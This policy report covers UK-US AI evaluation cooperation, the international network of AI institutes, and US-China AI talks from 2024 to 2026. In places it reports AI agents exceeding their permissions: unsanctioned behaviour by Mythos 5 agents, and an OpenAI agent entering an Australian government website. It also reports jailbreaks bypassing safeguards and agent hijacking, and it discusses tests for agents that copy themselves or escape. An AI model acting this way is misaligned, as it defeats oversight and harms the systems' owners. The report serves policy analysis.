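The technical report on o1 warned that its error bars did not show how the results might change with a different agent. This mattered because the early version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. A team that skipped this work would probably have found the model less capable.

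The institutes agreed more clearly about safeguards, which they tested only on Sonnet. CAISI usually bypassed them with publicly known jailbreaks, and UK AISI routinely did so with both public and private ones. Still, a common score would have been hard to define. NIST noted that people often disagree about which requests are harmful, and that developers' rules on acceptable use vary between jurisdictions, including the United States and Britain.

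### Joint work after the change of president

The joint work continued under the Trump administration, which had removed "safety" from CAISI's name and told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements they had made after working with CAISI and UK AISI. CAISI said it had completed its part of the research and evaluations in partnership with UK AISI. It still planned to work with the British on best practice in measurement and standards.

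OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) made clear that the companies took part voluntarily. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers had first thought some vulnerabilities in the company's agent were useless to an attacker. Researchers then combined them with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent in about half their attempts. Between May and August, UK AISI also tested safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI gave it prototypes of safeguards that were not public.

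The institutes' tests in 2024 produced scores that anyone could read, while those in 2025 mainly found faults for the companies to fix. UK AISI said its work with developers was meant to help governments understand the risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. The help with security gives companies a reason to keep offering access. It also means that outsiders learn about the results largely from the companies' own accounts.

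The institutes worked together more closely on the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese model from Moonshot AI, than on the tests of Sonnet and o1. They published one set of findings under both names, seven days after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the date by which it planned to release the weights. The assessment combined the British institute's simulated network with CAISI's method of placing models on a common scale of ability.

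Because they worked quickly, UK AISI and CAISI based Kimi K3's position on that scale on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which made its margin of error wider than for the other models. But a quick answer was more useful than a precise one, because the release of the weights was only days away.

A Chinese model is also an easier subject for the two governments than an American one. Neither had a domestic company's secrets to protect or expected to lose sales if the findings were bad. The partnership with the British on American models has led to fixes and private advice since 2024, but the joint reports with full sets of scores date from its first year.

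### A network of ten members

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its mission statement refers to "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, which allowed for members such as Kenya and Australia.

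China was not a member at the start. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025), published ten months after Chinese experts launched CnAISDA in Paris, lists the same ten members, still without China. This is further evidence that the lack of an institute was not the main obstacle to China's membership, although it is unclear whether China asked to join after the launch.

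The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already tried out a joint test in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and their experts met every week to coordinate. They used three public benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) and MMMLU (knowledge in fourteen languages).

NIST acknowledged that the mathematics and reading tests were probably saturated, meaning good models already scored close to the maximum. The institutes used them anyway because they wanted to learn how to run a test together, not to discover anything new about Llama.

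This was a sensible place to start because the Sonnet exercise, in which the institutes used different tasks, could not show whether they measured in the same way. When several institutes put the same questions to the same model, any difference in scores must come from chance or from their procedures. An easy test also helps, since an unexpectedly low score suggests a problem with the procedure.

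The causes of such differences can be trivial. If the correct answer to a problem is 1,200 and the model replies "1,200 apples", one institute's scoring program may accept the reply while another's accepts only the bare number. The second institute then records a lower score for the same model. Scores may also differ because one institute shows the model a few worked examples first, which usually helps.

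Working in fourteen languages adds opportunities for error. Some languages put a full stop where English puts a comma in a large number, so a scoring program may misread a correct answer. A clumsy translation can make a question harder than the original. If a model scores badly in Korean, the testers need somebody who reads Korean to find out whether the model or the translation is at fault. A small institute with few specialists in hacking or biology can still contribute language skills that a large one lacks.

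In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and attributed the new focus to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name leaves out "safety", which the British and American institutes had also dropped from their names earlier that year. This probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay involved.

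The change narrowed the network's stated purpose, but it suits the work its members do. They met again in Seoul in 2026 and produced a document on best practice in evaluation, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* presented as part of a continuing effort. Agreeing on a method does not oblige anyone to share results, or settle what a government should do if the results are bad.

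Some members cooperate more closely in pairs. In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security that dated from May 2024. According to the governments' statement, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, they will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and will explore exchanging staff and coordinating their evaluations. They also plan to share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Kenya are in the network but not the alliance, so they would need another way to receive those reports.

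### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

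The order came three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. UK AISI and US government agencies had helped test the model's security in the weeks before the launch, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. Read literally, the order shut out the British testers who had examined the model at Anthropic's request.

It is unclear whether the order cut off UK AISI. Ingham (2026), in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*, reported that Downing Street was lobbying for a British exemption, which suggests that Britain did not have one at first. But the request concerned British users in general, and the institute may have had a separate arrangement. UK AISI later published findings on unsanctioned behaviour by agents running on Mythos 5, so it must have had access to the model or to records of its behaviour at some point,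 either before or after the order.

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to look for software flaws and write exploits. Anthropic replied that most of its other models could find the same flaws, and that testers had not found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that defeats all of a model's safeguards, before launch. Amazon's technique was apparently much narrower, so it did not prove that the testers had missed a universal jailbreak. The government still treated the narrower fault as serious enough to justify a ban. Two years of shared testing had not produced an agreed rule for deciding when a fault is that serious.

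Access returned in stages over about three weeks, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. The US government first allowed trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5. Anthropic then strengthened its safeguards to block most uses of the Amazon technique, the government lifted most of the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 became available to all users again. Wider access to Mythos 5 was still pending, and Anthropic could say only that it hoped to include international partners.

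In return, Anthropic offered the US government more early access to models that might affect national security, and agreed to share information with it about jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Allied institutes might benefit if CAISI passed the information on, but the settlement did not obviously entitle them to early access or to the information.

The European Commission objected to the ban. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, says the Commission called security a shared problem and warned against discriminating between partners. The EU's legal powers over its own market were of little help here.

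The British and American testers kept working together after the episode. They published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 about three weeks after the restrictions eased.

### A second interruption

British testers lost access to some models again in September. Anthropic left UK AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models. By 25 September, ITPro had reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

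ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials were concerned about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. According to Minval Politika's summary, some suspected early in the month that the US government had asked Anthropic to exclude the institute, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic did not explain the decision, saying only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

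It is also unclear how far access was restored. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report on 11 October that the White House had reversed a decision to block British testing. Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the renewed access the next day, but he named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in the statement carried by The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The White House's reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so this example does not show that either company had resumed full access. Ministers had also never confirmed a wider loss of access.

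### What made the cooperation work

Similar institutes found it easy to start working together. UK AISI and CAISI both employed specialists who could test a model without regulating its developer, and these specialists could discuss agent design or scoring without involving a minister. But similarity can't explain the later interruptions, because in September 2026 both institutes still did the same kind of work and neither had gained or lost legal powers.

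Secrecy rules probably influenced how much the partners could share. Britain and the United States have exchanged intelligence for decades as members of an alliance, and Britain and Canada now intend to use that alliance's channels for sensitive reports about AI. The pilot with Singapore used a public model and public questions, so nobody had to disclose a secret. These few cases fit the explanation but cannot prove it, because the public record would not include anything Britain and the United States exchanged in secret.

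The institutes also dealt with the same developers, which was essential for testing unreleased models. Each company could give both institutes access and receive advice from both. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, so excluding the British also deprives the companies of useful help.

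Political will seems to have been the deciding factor, though leaders did not have to be enthusiastic. Governments had to sign the memorandum in 2024, but after that leaders mostly had only to avoid interfering. The cooperation continued in 2025 under an American administration that was suspicious of the idea of AI safety. Between July and September 2026, the main known change was that the White House wanted to see new models first, while the institutes, their secrecy arrangements and their developers stayed much the same.

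That conclusion is tentative, because Anthropic never explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1, and UK AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But technical staff could not have settled the matter between themselves, and a minister had to lobby to restore access.

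## What have the United States and China agreed, and who was in the room?

American and Chinese leaders or officials discussed AI at six government meetings between May 2024 and November 2026. Both sides accept that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, that the two countries will hold a dialogue on AI, and that they will set up a channel for AI incidents. Each of the other promises appears in only one government's account.

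| Meeting | American lead | Chinese lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | National Security Council and State Department | Foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | Separate accounts, no agreement |
| Lima, November 2024 | President Biden | President Xi | Human control of nuclear weapons use |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | President Trump | President Xi | A dialogue on AI, which China announced |
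| New York, 20 September 2026 | Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | He Lifeng, vice premier | First session of the new dialogue |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | President Trump | President Xi | The dialogue and an incident channel, in parallel texts |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | President Trump | President Xi | Differing accounts of a promise on human control |

The public record does not show that CAISI, CnAISDA or any member of CnAISDA attended any of these meetings. They may still have done so, since governments often name only the heads of a delegation, and a tester could attend as part of a department's team.

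### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva meeting was the first between the two governments devoted to AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's foreign ministry was supported there by the science ministry, the industry ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China. The foreign ministry had put its specialists on the United States in charge, rather than the officials who usually negotiate on AI governance. Geopolitechs concludes that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate. The Americans treated the Geneva talks as a specialised channel for managing risks.

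Each government published its own account. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and objected to American pressure on their AI industry, including export controls on chips. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. The Americans did not endorse this and seemed wary of firm words such as "rules" and "standards".

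CAISI was six months old at the time. Geopolitechs mentions senior American officials who worked on AI safety, but not CAISI, so it is unclear whether CAISI staff attended. CnAISDA did not exist yet, and although two of its later members, CCID and CAICT, belong to the industry ministry, there is no sign that either sent anyone.

Geopolitechs reported at the time that the two governments had agreed to hold a second round, but it never happened. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, AI Safety China described the following two years as a freeze in direct contact on AI safety.

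### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced that they had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not make such decisions alone.

Chinese experts also treat the statement as a shared commitment. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has called it an existing consensus and proposed extending it to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia.

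AI Safety China credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima statement. This is possible, as the talks took place only six months earlier, but the officials there reported no agreement on nuclear weapons. The leaders' advisers may have negotiated the statement separately.

The United States and China can each keep the Lima promise through orders to their own nuclear forces, however capable the other side's AI becomes, so the promise does not depend on testing anyone's model. The record does not show whether any institute took part, but the negotiators would not have needed one to write the promise.

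They would need technical help to make the promise more precise. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. A system that sorts radar warnings for a commander would therefore probably be allowed, even if the commander had only a few minutes to decide and no practical way to question its advice. In that case the system might largely determine the decision, even though a person would still make it.

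### Beijing, May 2026

On 19 May 2026, four days after Trump left Beijing, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced it, and the American side confirmed it only in television interviews.

Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, meaning limits to keep AI safe. He wanted some but thought they were hard to arrange between two competing countries. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the countries would set up a protocol on best practice to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminal or terrorist groups.

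The Chinese announcement did not mention this or any other aim. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off", a phrase that could cover much more than keeping models away from criminals. The governments had therefore agreed to talk but not publicly agreed on a subject.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety China. They began about 18 weeks after the summit.

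The record does not mention CAISI or CnAISDA at the summit. Beforehand, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, which is a CnAISDA member, publicly called for technical exchanges on safety evaluation and for exercises to rehearse AI-related risks. AI Safety China notes that such views are not government policy.

Jensen Huang, then head of the American AI chip company Nvidia, was present at the Beijing summit and again in Washington in September, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

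### The September talks between trade negotiators

China still avoided confirming the talks as they approached. On 7 September, an AFP reporter asked whether they would take place in mid-September. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied only that the two sides were in contact on AI, according to Phoenix TV's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026).

Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi began his state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussion as part of their consultations on economic and trade issues. Global Times reported that this was the eighth round of those consultations and that it also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism and said follow-up work would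 go through the same mechanism.

The commerce ministry's "first" is correct only for that mechanism, because the two governments had already held a dialogue in Geneva in 2024, led by diplomats and security officials. By 2026, tariff negotiators were responsible for the dialogue.

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, describes the session most fully. Bessent and He chaired it, and their teams discussed AI's risks and public benefits. The two sides agreed to set up a channel for major incidents and to meet again in the last quarter of the year. The report does not list the members of either team, and the record does not show whether CAISI or a Chinese laboratory sent anyone.

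### One dialogue with two names

The White House published its results from the Washington summit late on Friday, 25 September. China's State Council published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both:

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
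| Status | The countries "established" it | The sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Apart from the names, the texts are almost identical, so officials probably agreed most of the wording in advance. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests both governments counted the New York session as the first.

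Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also claimed the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's published wording does not support this. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a "dialogue on artificial intelligence", and a few days later Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) still called it a dialogue on AI. In November, Trump said that Xi liked the new term. Xi may have said so in private, but his government did not use it in these announcements.

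The difference in names doesn't have to change what the dialogue covers, because the US government now gives "AI" and "super intelligence" the same legal definition. The different names could still confuse people abroad, where "super intelligence" suggests something far more powerful. For example, if an ordinary AI agent broke into a bank's computers, that would be an "AI incident", but a Chinese official reading the American text might wonder whether it was also an "SI incident".

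The two governments could also disagree slightly over the dates. A session in October would meet only the American deadline, while one in late November would meet the Chinese deadline and, as it is usually read, the American one.

Xi told Trump during the visit that the two countries could work together to guard against the misuse of AI. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

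The quoted passages on AI do not name an agency to run the dialogue or the channel. The record does not show whether CAISI or CnAISDA had a part in the summit or in preparing its texts.

### The incident channel

After the summit, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

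Bessent has given one indication of its scope, saying that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. This makes the model's owner responsible for the warning, which is sensible because the owner has the records and may be able to shut the model down.

Bessent's description leaves difficult cases open. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. If the channel had existed then, his description might have required Washington to warn Beijing, because the model was American and the incident was arguably serious. But the agent had not broken into a Chinese system, and American officials might have thought they owed an explanation only to Australia. China could have replied that the same kind of agent might attack Chinese websites next.

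An agreement limited to incidents might also not cover worrying test results. If CAISI found that an unreleased model could shut down a power grid, nothing would yet have happened outside the laboratory, so the agreement might not require anyone to tell China. Yet the finding could be more useful to China than a warning after an attack.

At the September summit, the United States and China also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Their defence officials' crisis communications working group then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their maritime safety group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Even so, a planned memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it.

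Both governments have agreed to create the AI channel, but neither has publicly confirmed that it is working, named the people who would answer it, or reported an alert sent through it.

### Bessent's promise to exchange testing practices

On 6 November, He Lifeng held a video call with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), does not mention AI. It describes a discussion about trade, in which China complained about recent American economic restrictions. It also refers to carrying out what the presidents agreed in Beijing and Washington, which could include the AI dialogue.

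Four days later, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in a speech in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practice "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping people in command of the technology.

This is the closest the official talks have come to the work of an AI safety institute. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could make such an exchange without handing over a model or their most sensitive questions.

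But "expect" is weaker than "agreed", the word Bessent used for the incident channel. The September texts mention risks and benefits but not testing, and the Chinese accounts of Shenzhen do not mention an exchange of testing practices. The promise is therefore an American announcement that China has not publicly confirmed. The Straits Times' account of the speech does not identify who would carry out the exchange, and nothing in the record mentions a role for CAISI or CnAISDA.

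Bessent's stated aims have also changed quickly. In May, he wanted to keep models away from non-state actors. In September, he focused on the incident channel, and in November he added testing and then military decisions. These aims are compatible, but each needs different experts. A group chosen to discuss tariffs and an emergency contact could not compare test methods without help.

### Shenzhen and military decisions

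Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Chinese accounts are more general. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Chinese embassy in Washington also spoke only of human control in general.

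Both governments therefore support human control of AI, but this is a rule for armed forces only in the American account. Xi may have agreed to Bessent's version in the meeting, but without a Chinese text that repeats it, American officials could not hold China to it as they could to the Lima statement.

Bessent's own wording also contains two rules. One requires human involvement in any military decision that AI makes, and the other forbids autonomy only in major actions. If a ship's computer detects an incoming missile and fires at it before anyone can respond, it breaks the first rule, unless switching the system on beforehand counts as human involvement. It may not break the second, because shooting down one missile is hardly a major military action.

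Centrum.cz asks a similar question about attacks, namely whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. The Shenzhen understanding is so far a statement of principle. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump also described a wider agreement. He told Fox News on the day of the meeting that he and Xi both wanted AI regulation for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. Back at the White House, he announced that they would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the countries would negotiate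 them or how they would apply.

Trump's tone had clearly changed since September. The announcement may lead to a written agreement, but by itself it does not require a developer or a testing institute to do anything differently.

Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between keeping that lead and an agreement on military decisions.

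Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, travelled with Trump. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, but his presence is weak evidence that CAISI had any influence. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* called Bessent the lead American official on relations with China and reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the Commerce Department's new chip rule. The record does not show whether CAISI, CnAISDA or any CnAISDA member took part in Shenzhen.

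### Did the November session take place?

Shortly before the session was due, UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Their teams had been discussing the agenda, participants and topics, in person and online, as part of the trade talks. This report is the only source for the date, and whether the session took place is unconfirmed.

The Shenzhen summit was probably not the promised session. Bessent had said the summit would "advance" the dialogue, which suggests he saw the two as separate. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, a photo caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November. A photo caption is not strong evidence, but it fits the date UDN gave.

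If the teams met on 27 November, He and Bessent probably led them, since they had chaired the first session and the preparations went through their trade mechanism. Their role is also unconfirmed, as is any role for an institute. The session may have been postponed. The governments never held the second round that was meant to follow Geneva, so a scheduled date doesn't show that they met.

As of 3 December, the G20 summit in Miami had not yet taken place. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) gives its dates as 14 and 15 December and quotes Trump as saying that Xi would attend. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. According to AsiaOne, they would probably also have to settle the planned tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there.

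## What goes wrong when counterparts do not match, and what arrangements might work?

By November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. Trade negotiators lead the talks, while the people who understand the models work in other offices, which do not match across the two countries. Governments can work around much of this by choosing people for each task and writing down what they may promise. That would not solve another problem that emerged in 2026, when companies were slow to notice and report what their own AI agents had done.

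### An agency opposite a network

If CAISI sends a technical question to CnAISDA, a network of eight institutions, somebody has to decide which member answers. Two members might give different answers, and CAISI would not know which to treat as China's. Asia Society thinks the dialogue could push China to concentrate its frontier testing in a few members with more authority, and would welcome that. Until then, CAISI would do better to approach one laboratory about one job, as Singapore did when it worked with BAAI.

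Even a well-chosen laboratory would match only part of what CAISI does. CAISI's testers work closely with American developers and can draw on agencies that handle classified information. Asia Society did not see equivalent links between Chinese laboratories and China's security bodies. A researcher in Shanghai and a CAISI tester could discuss deceptive models fairly easily. They would have more trouble discussing biological weapons, because the researcher might not know what most worries the Chinese government and the tester would not be free to say much.

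Some of the difficulty comes from a lack of contact, which takes little effort to fix. In July 2026, Asia Society found that American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended.

Neither country's testers can commit their government. Suppose they agree on a test of whether an agent can copy itself to another computer, each run it on one model, and find that both models succeed. They can report the result, but nobody has to act on it. The governments could decide in advance what testers may promise on their own authority, such as answering a technical question within two days.

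How much this matters depends on the purpose of the talks. Sheehan expects governments to make the most important decisions on AI safety domestically, each for its own reasons. If he is right, testers mainly have to keep their own governments well informed, which does not require the power to bind anyone. A mutual promise to hold back certain models would be different, because each government would want the promise to come from someone who could keep it.

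### Cyber defence, content control and loss of control

The American executive order of June 2026 is about hacking. China's compulsory filing is mainly about political content, and China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers loss of control at some length. If the two governments promised to exchange "safety test results", both could keep the promise even if the Americans sent scores for exploit development and the Chinese sent figures on how often their models refuse political questions.

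Kimmel, a former American diplomat, similarly warns in *how trump and xi can do ai safety* that an agreement means little if the United States and China define its terms differently. In July, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". That phrase can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats.

The American vocabulary is also changing. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that Trump's order on "super intelligence" gives officials 60 days to develop a possible new federal definition of the term. If they define it more narrowly than AI, the "SI incidents" in the American text on the incident channel would cover less than the "AI incidents" in the Chinese one.

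Two governments can also recognise the same danger without having rules that deal with it. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that China's Framework is guidance and gives no outside evaluator a right to follow a model's training. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China, and publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering one. A Chinese delegation could therefore be sincerely worried about escaped agents and still have no rule requiring developers of open-weight models to guard against them, and the United States has no such rule either.

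The best answer is to describe events and avoid abstract nouns. "An agent reached a computer outside its test environment without permission" means much the same in English and Chinese, and CAISI and the Chinese standards committee TC260 already describe such escapes in similar terms. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with four jobs, the first of which is to agree on shared definitions. The others are routine exchange of information, notification procedures, and joint review after an incident. Kimmel thinks the two sides will never agree on censorship, so negotiators could leave out political content.

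### Access to models and the quarrel over distillation

Chinese requests for access to models can look to Washington like attempts to obtain American technology. Chinese officials have grounds for suspicion too. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, once the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, arguing for the talks. She said talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going", and that without it Americans would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Asia Society adds that close cooperation between American laboratories and their government can reinforce Beijing's view that these companies are part of the national-security state.

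A dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, has made access even more sensitive. On 8 September 2026, twelve days before the first session of the AI dialogue, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint security warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models and using a grey market of middlemen to get round restrictions on where customers could be. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction.

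Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, long after R1. The agencies may have the dates wrong. The inconsistency does not clear DeepSeek, but it gives Chinese officials an easy objection.

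China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), most of the ministry's reply defended distillation as a common practice and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. It also objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary commerce on behalf of private firms, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*.

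Bessent joined in on the day of the advisory, saying "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast. Less than two weeks later, he led the American side of the dialogue.

For testers, the agencies' advice to developers may matter more than the accusation. The agencies told American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. An evaluation can look like distillation to a developer, because testers also send large numbers of automated questions. A Chinese institute that tested an American model through an ordinary account might get deliberately weakened answers and unknowingly publish a wrong result. A developer could prevent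 this by registering the institute's account and agreeing a limit on questions, though the White House would probably want a say.

Kimmel would leave disputes such as export controls to the economic talks. That is harder now that the AI dialogue is part of those talks and has the same leaders. Still, the quarrel did not stop the first session, and the commerce ministry repeated, in the same statement as its threat, that China was willing to hold an AI dialogue.

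### CAISI's two roles, and a partner on the Entity List

CAISI publishes assessments of Chinese models and would also be the natural partner for Chinese testers. A Shanghai laboratory that told CAISI about a weakness in a Chinese model might worry that CAISI would publish it in its next report and that an American politician would then cite it in a speech. CAISI can't easily give up either role, since the same staff and skills serve both.

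The two governments could agree in writing not to publish what testers share in the dialogue unless the other government consents. CAISI would also look less like a prosecutor if it resumed publishing assessments of American models, using the same methods. Neither step would remove the suspicion, because American officials could still read the shared material and act on it.

US trade restrictions complicate work with one obvious partner, BAAI, which belongs to CnAISDA and tests models. Asia Society notes that the US government put BAAI on the Entity List in 2025, which means exporters need a licence to send it controlled goods, software or technical information. Attending the same meeting as BAAI's staff is not an export, but giving them an unpublished test might be, so lawyers would have to review each exchange. CAISI's position is more difficult because it belongs to the Commerce Department,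 which keeps the list.

Published material generally falls outside the export rules, so CAISI and BAAI could discuss public papers and toolkits. To go further, Washington could choose a different laboratory or write a licence for safety work. Both governments would lose something if BAAI did not take part, since only a few Chinese institutions do this kind of testing.

### Officials who leave and companies outside the room

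CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026, whereas Zhuang Rongwen had led the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) since 2018, according to Asia Society's July profile of the Chinese system. An American with a working relationship with CAC would have been valuable, but no head of CAISI stayed long enough to try to build one.

Turnover does the most damage to unwritten agreements. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks contains the understanding on military decisions. If Bessent left office, his successor would have to rely on a television interview and a vaguer Chinese account. Minutes that both sides approve, a fixed calendar of meetings and career civil servants as deputies would all help, and none of them requires much trust.

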